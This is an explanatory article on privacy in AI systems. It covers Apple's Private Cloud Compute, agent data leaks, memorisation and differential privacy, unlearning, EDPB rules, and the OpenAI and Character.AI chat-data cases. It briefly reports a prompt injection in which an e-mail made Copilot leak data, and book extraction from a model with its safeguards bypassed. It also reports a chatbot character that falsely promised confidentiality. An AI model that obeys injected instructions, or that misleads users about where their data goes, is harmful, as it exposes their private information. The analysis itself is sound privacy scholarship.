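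Cryptography can prove that a particular key signed a statement, but the statement is only as reliable as the chip that produced it. InfoQ therefore overstates the result when it describes it as cryptographic proof that no operator can access the data.

The same article quotes Jonathan Sandhu, a systems architect, who asks what happens if a government makes a demand of Google that Apple would have fought in court. If the design works, an order for old prompts would produce nothing, because neither company has kept them. Google could not easily obey an order to install recording software, because phones would not send data to software that Apple had not approved and logged. To collect new prompts, a government would have to make Google help with an attack on the hardware or make Apple approve the recording software.

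### What has arrived since June

Apple wrote in June that the Google machines would be "gradually ramping towards the complete set of protections" during a summer preview, so some protections were missing at the start. It also promised a conference talk that month and, later in the year, an updated security guide and details of a research programme.

Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026) reports that Ivan Krstić, Apple's head of security engineering, presented a scale from Level 0 to Level 3. At Level 0, users rely mostly on a company's policies. Level 3 adds defences against tampered hardware and side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as timing. Because Apple wrote the scale, it is more useful as a list of threats than as a rating.

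iOS 27, the release that includes the new Siri, came out on 14 September, the date of the security fixes that Mendes (2026), in *Here’s every security fix included in iOS 27 and iPadOS 27*, lists. It is less clear whether the full protections arrived with it. On 9 October, Apple's security blog still showed no post about PCC on Google Cloud after the June announcement, and so no notice that the ramp was complete.

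The security guide has changed, but perhaps not in the promised way. ConductAtlas, which tracks revisions to companies' published terms, compared two versions of the guide's table of contents. The newer version has chapters on agents and on how they call tools. No chapter title mentions Google Cloud, though a chapter with a more general title could still cover it. ConductAtlas recorded no further change to the guide's front page between 14 August and 21 October.

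One of the new chapters describes a "Multi-Turn Agent" that works over a persistent connection with "bounded cross-request state". The agent has to remember the previous question to hold a conversation, so some data now outlasts the request that supplied it. This is still far from permanent storage, but "stateless" applies less strictly than it did in 2024, when PCC's central promise was to keep nothing after each response.

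Users also want an assistant to remember them between conversations. Apple stores that history outside PCC, in the new Siri app, which syncs past conversations between a user's devices through iCloud, Apple's online storage service. Google is building memory into the servers of its comparable service, Private AI Compute. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announces a persistent store that protects a user's data across devices. Such a store has to keep the data unreadable to others, because deleting it would defeat the store's purpose.

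### A dinner for six

The day after Apple's June announcement, Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, published an objection that would apply even if PCC worked perfectly. He thinks PCC probably stops Apple and Google from reading what it processes, but that a useful agent has to send information out.

In Green's example, an agent has to arrange a business dinner for six. It must find an evening when everyone is in town, find a suitable restaurant with a free table, book it and invite the guests. The agent learns from the user's messages that one guest, Mike, is badly allergic to Szechuan peppercorn, and the same messages reveal that he is having an affair.

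Private processing covers the first part of the job. The agent reads the messages, works out the dates and rules out some cuisines, and the server then deletes its copy. To find a table, the agent has to query an outside service. It might send a search engine a short query, or give a more powerful AI model thirty facts about the guests and ask for a restaurant that suits them all. The second method could well give better results, but it would also disclose a great deal of private information, even if nobody broke the encryption or misused the server.

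Green worries that three groups could exploit this. A company that designs the agent and also runs the search service could sell advertising based on what billions of people want, which it would learn from conversations it was never able to read. A stranger could send the user a message containing a prompt injection. And a government could require agents to report suspected crimes, which might only require changing the agent's instructions.

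The second danger has already appeared in a real product. Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* reports that researchers at Aim Security showed in 2025 that a single malicious e-mail could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak private data. Microsoft fixed the flaw before anyone was known to have exploited it. Siri also has access to private data, reads text from strangers and can send information out. Encrypting its requests would not prevent this kind of attack.

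### What Siri can contact

Apple has a partial reply, because Siri's access to the outside is more limited than that of Green's imagined agent. In its announcement of the new Siri, Apple (2026) says that the index of the user's messages, photos and other content works entirely on the device, as do the tools for acting in apps. For current information, Siri uses Apple's own Search service. The documentation does not describe an agent that can browse anywhere or consult any AI model.

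However, Apple's *Search & Privacy*, dated 26 October 2026, confirms the main point of the objection. When Siri needs information from the web, it may send Apple the user's request "or a subset of it", and Apple may store what it receives. Apple uses these queries to respond and to improve its search models, and may pass a small random sample to other search tools for evaluation. It does not link the queries to the user's account. Users can turn off storage for improving Search, but Apple still stores Siri searches if a separate setting for improving Siri is on.

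Applied to the dinner, Apple's documents give roughly this picture:

| Step | Where the data goes | What protects it there |
|---|---|---|
| Find a date and choose a cuisine | The phone and, if needed, PCC | PCC's technical limits |
| Look for a restaurant | Apple's Search service | Apple's privacy policy, and separation from the user's account |
| Book the table | A booking app that works with Siri | The app's own terms |
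| Invite the guests | The guests' phones | The guests' discretion |

Removing the account name helps less when the query itself is revealing. A search for a quiet restaurant near a named company's office, for six people on a given evening, might identify the host to anyone who knows the company. The privacy risk depends heavily on which "subset" of the request leaves, and neither of Apple's privacy pages describes a check that would keep Mike's affair out of it. If a model writes the query, this protection is probabilistic, not guaranteed.

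Data can also leave Apple's systems in other ways. If the user has turned on the ChatGPT extension and signed in to an account, Apple's *ChatGPT Extension & Privacy* warns that OpenAI may log requests and attachments and train on them. MacDailyNews' *Apple intros permission popup for AI features sending data to Google Cloud* (2026) reports that Apple has also asked for permission since July before sending data to Google Cloud. Google Cloud is the only one of these destinations where PCC's limits still apply.

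For some lookups, Apple can hide the question itself. Private information retrieval lets a phone fetch one record from a server without revealing which one. Suppose the server holds records *x*₁ to *x*ₙ and the phone wants record *j*. In one standard method, the phone sends *n* encrypted numbers, E(*b*₁) to E(*b*ₙ), where *b*ⱼ is 1 and all the others are 0. The encryption allows the server to multiply and add without decrypting:

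E(*b*₁)·*x*₁ + … + E(*b*ₙ)·*x*ₙ = E(*x*ⱼ)

The server has used every record in the same way, so it cannot determine which one the phone will decrypt. Apple uses private information retrieval to identify things in pictures, among other tasks. The method suits a fixed collection of records. It could perhaps supply a list of restaurants but not book a table, because the restaurant has to know the time and the number of guests.

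Green concludes that no cryptographic method can protect users from an agent programmed to disclose their data, and that any protection has to come from law, politics and commercial incentives. This is right about cryptography, but egress control and information-flow control can also restrict what an agent sends. A harness like the one in FIDES could label Mike's messages as private and block any search query derived from them. This would stop the affair from leaking, even if an injected instruction directed the agent to reveal it. It would also block a search for Italian restaurants if the agent had chosen Italian food because of Mike's allergy, unless the user approved the disclosure.

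## Data stored in model weights: VaultGemma, FlexOlmo and filtered training

Private Cloud Compute can delete a prompt because the prompt is in memory or on a disk, where software can find it. If a company trains a model on the same text, part of the text may end up in the model's weights, and deleting the original file does not remove that part.

During training, a program compares the model's prediction for each token (a word or part of a word) in a passage with the actual token, then adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. Most passages change the weights in ways that many other passages do too, which is how a model learns grammar. An unusual passage, or one that appears many times, can change them enough that the model predicts that exact text. If a model gives each correct token a probability of 0.5, it will reproduce a 50-token passage about once in 10¹⁵ attempts.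 At 0.99 per token, it will do so about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61).

Suppose the company with the shared drive trains its office assistant on everything in the drive, including the payroll file, and later deletes the file. Deleting it doesn't change the model's weights, so prompting the assistant with the right opening words may still produce someone's salary. File permissions don't prevent this, because nobody has to open the file. An administrator can't search the weights for the salary either, because training spreads the information across many weights that also affect other text.

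Commercial models can reproduce long passages from their training data. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four models from 2025 in *Extracting books from production language models*. With its safeguards bypassed, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet output entire books almost word for word, in one case reproducing 95.8% of the text. Well-known books probably appear in training data many times, so one person's salary is much less likely to come out this way. Newer models may have better safeguards, but a safeguard that blocks an answer doesn't change the weights.

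Developers dispute that memorising training data amounts to storing a copy. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) states that a model memorises "attributes of its training data" and can sometimes generate that data statistically. This is a fair description of the mechanism, but the distinction makes little difference to an employee whose salary is shown to a colleague.

### Differential privacy

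Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced differential privacy in 2006 as a way to limit how much any one record can affect a published result. For AI, the result is the trained model. Let M be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be two sets of training data that differ in a single record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

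Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

When ε and δ are small, training with the record gives nearly the same distribution of models as training without it. The inequality also holds for the results of anything someone later does with the model, such as its responses to prompts.

Google trained VaultGemma, its 2025 model with one billion weights, with differential privacy at ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Since e² ≈ 7.4, including a record in training can raise the probability of any outcome to at most 7.4 times what it would be without that record, plus δ. How well this protects the record depends on what an attacker wants to know.

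With ε = 2, an attacker can still learn quite a lot about whether a record was in the training data. The odds can rise by a factor of 7.4, so an attacker who starts out 50% sure could, in the worst case, become 88% sure. Rare secrets are much better protected. Suppose one record contains a random ten-digit account number that appears nowhere else. A model trained without that record would produce the number in response to a given prompt about once in ten billion attempts. Training on the record can raise this to at most 8.5 in ten billion.

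Google obtained this guarantee by changing how the weights move during training. For each record *i* in a batch, the program calculates a gradient *g*ᵢ, the list of changes to the weights that would make that record more probable. It then clips the gradient, which means shrinking it if its length exceeds a limit *C*:

*ḡ*ᵢ = *g*ᵢ · min(1, *C* / ‖*g*ᵢ‖)

However strange a record is, it can now push the weights only a distance *C*. The program adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise, and divides by the batch size *B*:

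update = (Σ *ḡ*ᵢ + noise) / *B*

The noise added to each weight has a standard deviation of σ*C*, where σ was about 0.61 for VaultGemma. In any direction, the noise's standard deviation is therefore about 61% of the largest push a single record can give, which makes that push hard to detect. Pushes shared by thousands of records remain detectable, which is why private training needs very large batches. VaultGemma's batches averaged about 518,000 records over 100,000 updates. The program also picks each batch at random, so an attacker doesn't know which updates used a given record.

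The value of δ deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets. The definition of differential privacy would allow a procedure that published each record in full with probability δ, so researchers normally want δ to be well below one divided by the number of records. Google's dataset has 13 trillion tokens, which makes about 12.7 billion of VaultGemma's 1,024-token records. With that many records, δ would allow 1.4 of them to be published on average. Clipping and noise don't fail by publishing whole records at random, so this is a weakness in the stated guarantee and not evidence of a leak.

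### What VaultGemma gained and lost

Sinha and colleagues tested VaultGemma for memorisation with about a million samples of training text. They gave the model 50 tokens from each sample and checked whether it continued with the next 50, either exactly or with up to 10% of the text changed. Every earlier Gemma model trained without differential privacy had reproduced some passages. They detected none from VaultGemma, although it used the older design and training methods of Gemma 2.

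VaultGemma's training method made it much less capable. The table shows percentage scores for VaultGemma, Google's ordinary model of the same size, and a slightly larger OpenAI model from 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| School science (ARC-Easy) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
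| Everyday social situations (SIQA) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not reported |

Privacy explains only part of the gap, because Google also trained Gemma 3 with newer methods. But the pattern is the expected result of limiting each record's influence. That limit makes facts that appear in only a few documents harder to learn, much as it does private details, so general knowledge suffers most, while skills that nearly every document supports suffer less.

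*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports that VaultGemma also states falsehoods more often than Gemma 3 1B. On science topics, VaultGemma's answers had an average factual accuracy score of 39.5%, against 50.4% for Gemma and 39.1% for GPT-2. On AI topics, VaultGemma scored 43.2% and Gemma 51.9%. A company that chose VaultGemma to protect people in the training data would therefore get a model that makes things up more often, possibly about those same people.

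Developers could avoid much of this burden by training an ordinary model first and using differential privacy only when they train it further on a smaller set of private data (fine-tuning). Sinha and colleagues object that this protects only the smaller set. Anything the model memorised earlier stays in the weights, and calling the result "private" could mislead people. The objection is sound for personal data scraped from the web, but a hospital worried only about its own patient records might reasonably accept the compromise.

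### A sequence is not a person

VaultGemma's guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words of English, rather than a whole document or a person. Google's program split long documents across sequences, and it could sample the same document up to seven times. The guarantee treats each repeat as a separate record.

Protection weakens quickly as more sequences contain the same information. For *k* sequences, the standard bound replaces e^ε with e^(*k*ε) and also increases δ. If the account number is in a short document that the program sampled seven times, the factor becomes e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million. The chance of the model producing the number could then rise from one in ten billion to about one in 7,000. At twelve sequences, the bound exceeds 100% and so no longer limits that chance.

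These are worst cases, not predictions, and the memorisation test found no leak even though the training data contained repeats. However, that test looked for passages in their original wording, so it would not have detected a fact about someone that dozens of web pages state in different words. To guarantee protection for each person, Google would have to find all the text about that person and treat it as one record. This is feasible for a hospital with numbered patient files, but very hard for the web, where most names belong to several people and many passages describe someone without naming them.

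### Modules that an owner can withdraw

FlexOlmo, from the Allen Institute for AI, limits where in the model the data can go. It uses a mixture of experts, a design in which each layer of the model has several small networks, called experts, and a router that chooses which of them process each token. Developers normally train all the experts together, so data from any source can affect any of them. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, have each data owner train one separately:

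1. The developers train a model with seven billion parameters on public text and give every owner a copy.
2. The owner places a second expert beside the public one in each layer and trains only these new experts, along with their entries in the router, on private data. Everything else stays frozen.
3. The owner hands over the trained module and keeps the data.
4. The developers combine the modules from all the owners into one model.
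5. If an owner withdraws, the developers delete that owner's module and its router entries.

The fourth step works because the public model is frozen. Experts trained to work with the same public expert can also work with one another, even though their owners never shared any data. For a token represented by the vector *x*, the router gives expert *i* the score **r**ᵢ · *x*, and the experts with the highest scores process the token. Once the developers have deleted expert *i* and **r**ᵢ, no calculation in the model uses them.

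Shi and colleagues trained a version of FlexOlmo on public text and seven other datasets, including news, computer code and Reddit posts. The seven datasets stood in for private data, though several were public. The full model has 37 billion parameters and scored an average of 52.4 on 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model alone. Shi and colleagues claim a 41% improvement in their abstract, but the increase between these averages is 24%.

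Keeping the data separate lowers performance somewhat. In a smaller test with four datasets, FlexOlmo scored 47.8, while an ordinary mixture of experts trained on all the data together scored 51.5. That model used about twice as much computing power in training, though, and with equal computing power it scored 46.3. FlexOlmo loses much less performance than VaultGemma, although the two systems protect against different things.

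To test withdrawal, the researchers removed the news module. The model got worse at writing news and stayed about the same on unrelated tasks.

### What withdrawal does not undo

A module can leak its training data while it is in use. Shi and colleagues gave several models the opening words of 10,000 documents from the mathematics dataset and counted how many documents they could recover nearly word for word. They recovered 1.6% from a model trained on that dataset and 0.7% from FlexOlmo with the mathematics module included. They also recovered 0.1% from a public model that was not trained on the dataset, since some text is easy to guess. The mathematics module was trained on its data three times, so other modules would probably leak less. But 0.7% of a hospital's files could include thousands of patients' records, and Shi and colleagues advise owners of sensitive data to train their modules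 with differential privacy.

Deleting the module later does not retrieve text that has already leaked or remove copies of the module from other people's computers. The Allen Institute has published FlexOlmo's weights, so an owner who withdrew from such a release could affect only future versions. Withdrawal also fails if the same text is in the public data or in another owner's module.

In the basic design, deleting a module removes its dataset's influence, as Shi and colleagues guarantee, but an optional step they offer leaves a small trace. After combining the modules, the developers can adjust the whole router using public documents that resemble each private dataset. The private data affects which documents they choose, and the adjustment also changes the other modules' router entries, so deleting one module does not reverse all the changes. The trace is unlikely to reveal anyone's records,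 but an owner who needs complete removal should ask the developers to skip this step or repeat it after the withdrawal.

Removing a module is also a crude way to delete one person's data. If one patient objects, the hospital can withdraw its whole module or train a new one without that patient's file. In the experiments, training a module took 50 billion tokens, compared with a trillion for the public model. Retraining a module therefore takes far less computation than training the whole model again, but still too much to repeat for every request.

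### Filtering the training data

The simplest way to keep information out of a model's weights is to remove it from the data before training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works for knowledge relevant to biological weapons. The method and its limits also apply to personal data.

O'Brien and colleagues' filter first searches every document for terms from a list. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92%, go straight into the training data. A small language model then checks the rest to identify which to remove. Because the search clears most documents, this second check used only 0.83% as much computing power as training the main model. They also tried a stronger filter that skips the second check and removes every document with two or more of the terms, which was 8.42% of the main training data.

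Researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without filtering the training data. The filtered models did far worse on questions about the removed subject, and in one question format they did no better than guessing. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on everything else.

The more important test was whether further training could restore the missing knowledge. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train it further, and earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred training steps. O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text on the removed subject. The models still had much less of the knowledge than the unfiltered one. This is strong evidence that the knowledge was missing from the weights rather than hidden, though an attacker with more data and computing power could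 presumably restore more of it.

The filtered models could still use information in the prompt. They answered well when given a scientific abstract that contained the answer. An agent that can search the web could find such a text itself.

This is a serious gap for dangerous knowledge, but it may be what a company wants for personal data. If the company filters the payroll file out of the training data and lets the assistant look up salaries when necessary, the figures stay in a file that has permissions and a label and can be deleted. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for sensitive biology, in which a provider connects the database only for users it trusts.

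Personal data is harder to filter than a branch of science. A program can recognise a national insurance number by its format, but a sentence such as "the head teacher resigned after her diagnosis" contains no suspicious term, yet may identify the teacher to people in her town. A model can also infer a removed fact from related facts that the filter missed.

### Unlearning after training

Most companies have already trained the model when someone asks them to delete data. Retraining without that data would work, but it can cost as much as the original training. Machine unlearning is an attempt to get the same result by adjusting the existing model.

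O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with one of the best such methods, circuit breaking. Circuit breaking trains a model to scramble its internal processing of text on a chosen subject while leaving other processing alone. In ordinary tests, it suppressed the unwanted knowledge about as well as filtering. The researchers then trained both kinds of model on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology. The filtered models still lacked the unwanted knowledge, but the circuit-breaking models soon recovered it.

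The information cannot have come from the articles, so it must have been in the weights all along. A company that tested the model before this extra training would have concluded that the unlearning had succeeded. Such training need not be malicious, since businesses routinely fine-tune models on their own documents.

One advantage of circuit breaking was that it made models worse at using the unwanted information even when the prompt contained it, so O'Brien and colleagues recommend combining it with filtering. But no combination they tried withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information in the prompt. They also added false documents about the subject to the training data, hoping to make the truth harder to relearn. This helped little and often raised the models' scores on the questions it was meant to make them get wrong.

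Deletion from weights is hard to verify. An administrator can check that a disk no longer holds a file, but testers can only check a model by trying to extract the data. If they fail, the data may be gone, or they may have used the wrong prompt. The ideal check would compare the model with one retrained without the data, but a company able to retrain the model would use the new one instead. The comparison would also be inexact, because two training runs on identical data can give different weights.

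FlexOlmo and filtering avoid most of this difficulty because the evidence is outside the weights. An auditor can check that a module is absent or that a document was not in the training data.

### When a model counts as personal data

The GDPR covers personal data but not anonymous data. People can therefore demand erasure from a model's weights only if the weights contain personal data, in which case whoever holds the model has legal duties towards the people concerned.

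The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators that enforce the GDPR, found that personal data can remain "absorbed" in model weights, so weights are not always anonymous even though they are only numbers (EDPB, 2024). Regulators must judge each model separately. A model counts as anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, it is very unlikely that someone could extract their data from the weights and very unlikely that the data could appear in an answer, even by accident. The test covers all the means that people are reasonably likely to use to obtain the data, taking into account their cost and the technology available.

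The EDPB does not consider some models anonymous under any circumstances, such as one fine-tuned to imitate a particular person's voice. For other models, regulators may demand stronger evidence if the weights are published, since anyone can then attack them by any method, than if only a company's staff can use the model. The EDPB lists differential privacy among the techniques that count in a developer's favour, but warns that passing a test shows resistance only to the attacks tested. That limit applies to VaultGemma's clean result as much as to unlearning.

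In July 2026 the EDPB adopted a more detailed draft, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which treats anonymity as relative, so the same data can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another that has more information. Anonymity can also lapse as techniques improve, and the EDPB expects AI agents to make identifying people cheaper. A contract that forbids users from extracting data can support technical measures but does not replace them.

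The draft also proposes a test that closely resembles differential privacy. Suppose someone uses a dataset or model to infer something about John Smith. The test compares the result with what the same process would give if all his records were missing. If the inference works equally well without them, it comes from general knowledge about people like him and does not make the data personal.

VaultGemma's guarantee uses the same comparison but removes only one sequence, whereas the EDPB's version removes everything about the person. A developer therefore can't present ε = 2 alone as proof of anonymity. Even with a guarantee for each person, a regulator would still have to decide whether a factor of 7.4 keeps the risk insignificant.

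A companion draft, the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), acknowledges that developers cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model with current technology. If a developer has accidentally collected especially sensitive data, such as health records, the draft calls for filtering before training, deletion from the dataset, extraction tests and output filters. Unlearning could become an alternative to output filters or retraining if it can one day guarantee deletion. The EDPB took comments on the draft until 30 October.

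Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), a legal commentary, welcomes the admission but criticises the draft because its requirements do not always reflect it. Output filters, for example, can stop a chat service from repeating someone's diagnosis, but the diagnosis stays in the weights, and anyone who obtains those weights can run them without the filter. The EDPB's own 2024 opinion recognises that such measures may do nothing against direct extraction.

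Regulators are meanwhile dealing with companies case by case. In its *statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools and AI model training* (2026), published on 4 December, the Irish Data Protection Commission reports recent talks with several global technology companies that it supervises for the whole EU. Agents make the question of what models retain from training data more pressing, because they handle e-mails, calendars and files that were never on the public web. If a company trains on that material, a user who later deletes an e-mail may have no way to find out whether a model can still reproduce it.

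## Stored chats in court and in bankruptcy: OpenAI and Character.AI

A company can delete a saved chat far more easily than something a model has learned, but outsiders can also decide what happens to the chat. In 2025 a US court stopped OpenAI from deleting its users' chats. In 2026 the chatbot company Character.AI went bankrupt and put its users' chats up for sale.

### The order to stop deleting

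When someone deletes a chat in ChatGPT, it disappears from their account immediately, and OpenAI normally erases it from its systems within 30 days. OpenAI also erases logs of API requests, which come from other companies' software, after 30 days. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) lists an exception to both rules for data that the law requires the company to keep.

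That exception became important because of a copyright case. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and the courts later combined its suit with those of other publishers and authors. The publishers object to OpenAI training models on their articles and claim that ChatGPT reproduces those articles for users. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona T. Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data" that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it.

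OpenAI put the data in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open. It asked Wang to reconsider, then appealed to District Judge Sidney Stein, who upheld the order on 26 June. Stein noted that OpenAI's terms allowed it to keep data for legal proceedings. Wang refused to let individual users join the case to object.

A new order on 9 October ended OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats, effective 26 September. But logs already saved under the first order remain available in the case, and OpenAI must still keep data on any accounts the Times has flagged (quoted in Willison, 2025, *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*).

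Later that month, OpenAI wrote that it still held some user data from April to September 2025 and would not hand it to anyone "at this time". The period presumably starts in April because, when the order arrived, OpenAI's servers still held chats that users had deleted in the previous 30 days. OpenAI no longer had to keep chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. While the order was in force, OpenAI's only answer to whether it broke European privacy law was that the company had to follow the law.

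### Why the publishers wanted deleted chats

The publishers had a reasonable argument. They could test ChatGPT themselves, but OpenAI had already accused the Times of manipulating prompts to make it reproduce articles. Ordinary users' chats are better evidence of what ChatGPT normally does. Someone who has used it to read an article without paying also has a reason to delete the chat, so the chats that survive may understate how often this happens.

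If one chat in 10,000 reproduced an article, and users deleted half of those chats but only 5% of all others, the rate among the remaining chats would be about 0.53 in 10,000, roughly half the true rate. Nobody had shown that users behave this way, and OpenAI called the publishers' request speculative. But the publishers could hardly prove what the deleted chats contained while OpenAI kept erasing them.

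This argument supports keeping a sample of deleted chats better than keeping all of them. ChatGPT has so many users that a random 1% of those chats would probably have given a good estimate of the rate of copying, although it would have missed most individual cases.

American courts generally expect a company to suspend routine deletion of relevant evidence once it anticipates a lawsuit. Without that duty, a company could destroy evidence by setting a short deletion period. In Europe, the GDPR's right to erasure does not cover data needed to establish, exercise or defend legal claims.

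Records also matter outside copyright cases. If a chatbot gives a teenager dangerous advice and nobody keeps the conversation, the family may be unable to prove what happened. Auditors have the same problem with an agent that deletes its logs, which is why Syracuse University's IT staff objected to the lack of central records in Claude Cowork.

OpenAI could in principle compare each answer with the publishers' articles before deleting it and keep only a count of the matches. This would protect users much better than storing everything. But the publishers would have to trust their opponent to design the search and report the result honestly, which the next dispute showed they were unwilling to do.

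### Twenty million chats

The preservation order required OpenAI to keep data but not to hand it over, which was the subject of a separate dispute. The publishers first asked for 120 million chats, and OpenAI offered a random sample of 20 million consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI later proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant chats.

The publishers wanted the whole sample, and on 7 November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce it after removing identifying details. In December she refused to reconsider, and Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026.

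OpenAI argued that 99.99% of the chats had nothing to do with the case. If so, about 2,000 of the 20 million were relevant, and OpenAI had to disclose the rest to the publishers' lawyers and experts too. The publishers replied that chats containing none of their text still matter, because they show what people use ChatGPT for and how often it copies. This is a fair point, since calculating that frequency requires the total number of chats, but OpenAI could have supplied the total without the chats' contents.

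The judges relied on three protections for users: the sample was a tiny part of OpenAI's logs, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a court order restricted who could see the chats and for what purpose. However, a chat can identify its author even without a name, and the court order works only if the lawyers and experts obey it.

The sample came from older chats already in OpenAI's ordinary storage, not from the data that OpenAI kept under the order of May 2025. A chat that a user deleted in 2023 was probably unaffected by either order, because OpenAI's software would have erased it long before either judge ruled.

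The combined suits were still pending in November 2026, according to the Authors Alliance in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*.

### Two ways to escape the order

Some of OpenAI's customers escaped the preservation order entirely, for two very different reasons.

| Customers | Normal retention | Effect of the order |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | OpenAI kept deleted chats |
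| ChatGPT Team | Each user decides; deleted or unsaved chats go within 30 days | OpenAI kept deleted chats |
| Ordinary API | Logs go after 30 days | OpenAI kept the logs |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | The customer's administrators decide; deleted chats go within 30 days | None, because the order did not cover them |
| API with zero data retention | OpenAI never logs prompts or answers | None, because there was nothing to keep |

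At a hearing on 27 May 2025, Wang clarified that her order to preserve chats excluded enterprise customers. The exclusion was a legal decision, since OpenAI stores these customers' chats and deletes them on much the same schedule as everyone else's, and so could have kept them too. Wang could have included them, and another judge could do so in another case.

Customers with zero data retention agreements did not need an exclusion from the order, because OpenAI processes their requests and returns answers without logging either. When the order arrived, OpenAI had no past prompts or answers from these customers to preserve, whatever the judge thought of their privacy.

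A zero-retention agreement is still a contract, so it protects the customer only if OpenAI's system works as the contract describes. A programmer might leave a debugging log switched on, or a crash report might capture part of a prompt. The customer can't tell from the answers whether OpenAI has logged anything. With Apple's stateless servers, a phone can at least check which software will receive its request, but OpenAI's customers have to rely on the company's word and whatever audits it allows.

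The agreement also covers only certain endpoints, the addresses to which a program sends its requests. OpenAI may store requests sent to other endpoints. And the business using the API may keep its own copy of every conversation, which a court could order it to preserve.

A court can also order a company to start keeping records. In 2007, film studios were suing TorrentSpy, a search site for shared files, in a federal court in California. TorrentSpy did not log its visitors' activity, but the court ruled that the data passing through its servers' memory counted as stored information and ordered it to begin saving that data. The site soon blocked searches from the United States. Wang's order did not go that far, but zero retention reliably protects only past data, because an order like the one against TorrentSpy could end the protection for every later prompt to an AI company.

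### Character.AI's archive

Character.AI let people hold long conversations with invented characters. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) reports that the company stored every exchange on its servers, which let users return to a character after weeks or months. It also gave the company a large archive of intimate conversations, which became one of its few valuable assets when it ran out of money.

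Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, after lawsuits over the suicides of teenage users. Its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) invited bids for all or nearly all of its assets. On 14 November, Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company created the day before, as the first bidder for everything outside a separate deal with Disney. The bidder offered to pay $10 million and take on some of Character.AI's debts. The cash comes to less than 50 cents for each US account, and it also covers the brand, apps and AI models.

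The planned sale covered chats from more than 21 million US accounts, of which more than 2.1 million belonged to registered minors. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026), each chat was linked to the user's profile and internet address, and to risk scores if the company had flagged the user. Some users had discussed self-harm or eating disorders with characters that posed as therapists.

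Character.AI's privacy policy stated, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) describes a test by two consumer groups in which a "therapist" character made a broader promise, that "anything you share here stays just between you and me". The company's servers were storing the conversation at the time. The promise was only model output, and nothing in the storage system enforced it.

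The first contract did little to replace these promises. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) found that Character.AI's statements to the buyer about user consent and age checks would lapse when the sale closed. The contract required a court order letting the chats move without fresh consent and protecting the buyer from claims over earlier conversations. The buyer accepted no privacy or safety rules for the period after the sale.

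### How the states changed the sale

Congress added a rule for this situation to US bankruptcy law in 2005, after the toy retailer Toysmart went bankrupt and tried to sell customer data that it had promised never to share. If a bankrupt company's privacy policy forbids passing on personal data, the company can sell that data only with a court's approval. The court must first have an independent ombudsman appointed to examine the effect on privacy, and it cannot approve the sale if someone shows that the sale would break other laws.

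*Keeping Kids Safe* (Nguyen, 2026) reported on 18 November that Oregon's attorney general had secured a court-appointed monitor to review the sale of the chats. On 23 November, the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia filed an objection. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) quotes their argument that state law bars the sale of users' personal information, especially chats that users wrote as minors or that contain sensitive data. If the court agrees, the bankruptcy rule gives it a direct reason to refuse the sale.

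The attorneys general also objected that the buyer would not have to honour requests to delete data and could sell the chats again. They wanted the court to reject Smirks and Pangs as the first bidder and to keep children's chats and other sensitive data out of any sale. Constantin (2026) reported in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* that the judge approved Smirks and Pangs the next day, after Character.AI had disclosed that the investment firm Octave Advisors was backing the bidder.

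Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), published on 2 December, Character.AI described different terms for adults and minors:

- Adults' accounts, characters and chat histories move to the new owner with the platform.
- Accounts of users under 18, and the data associated with them, do not move.

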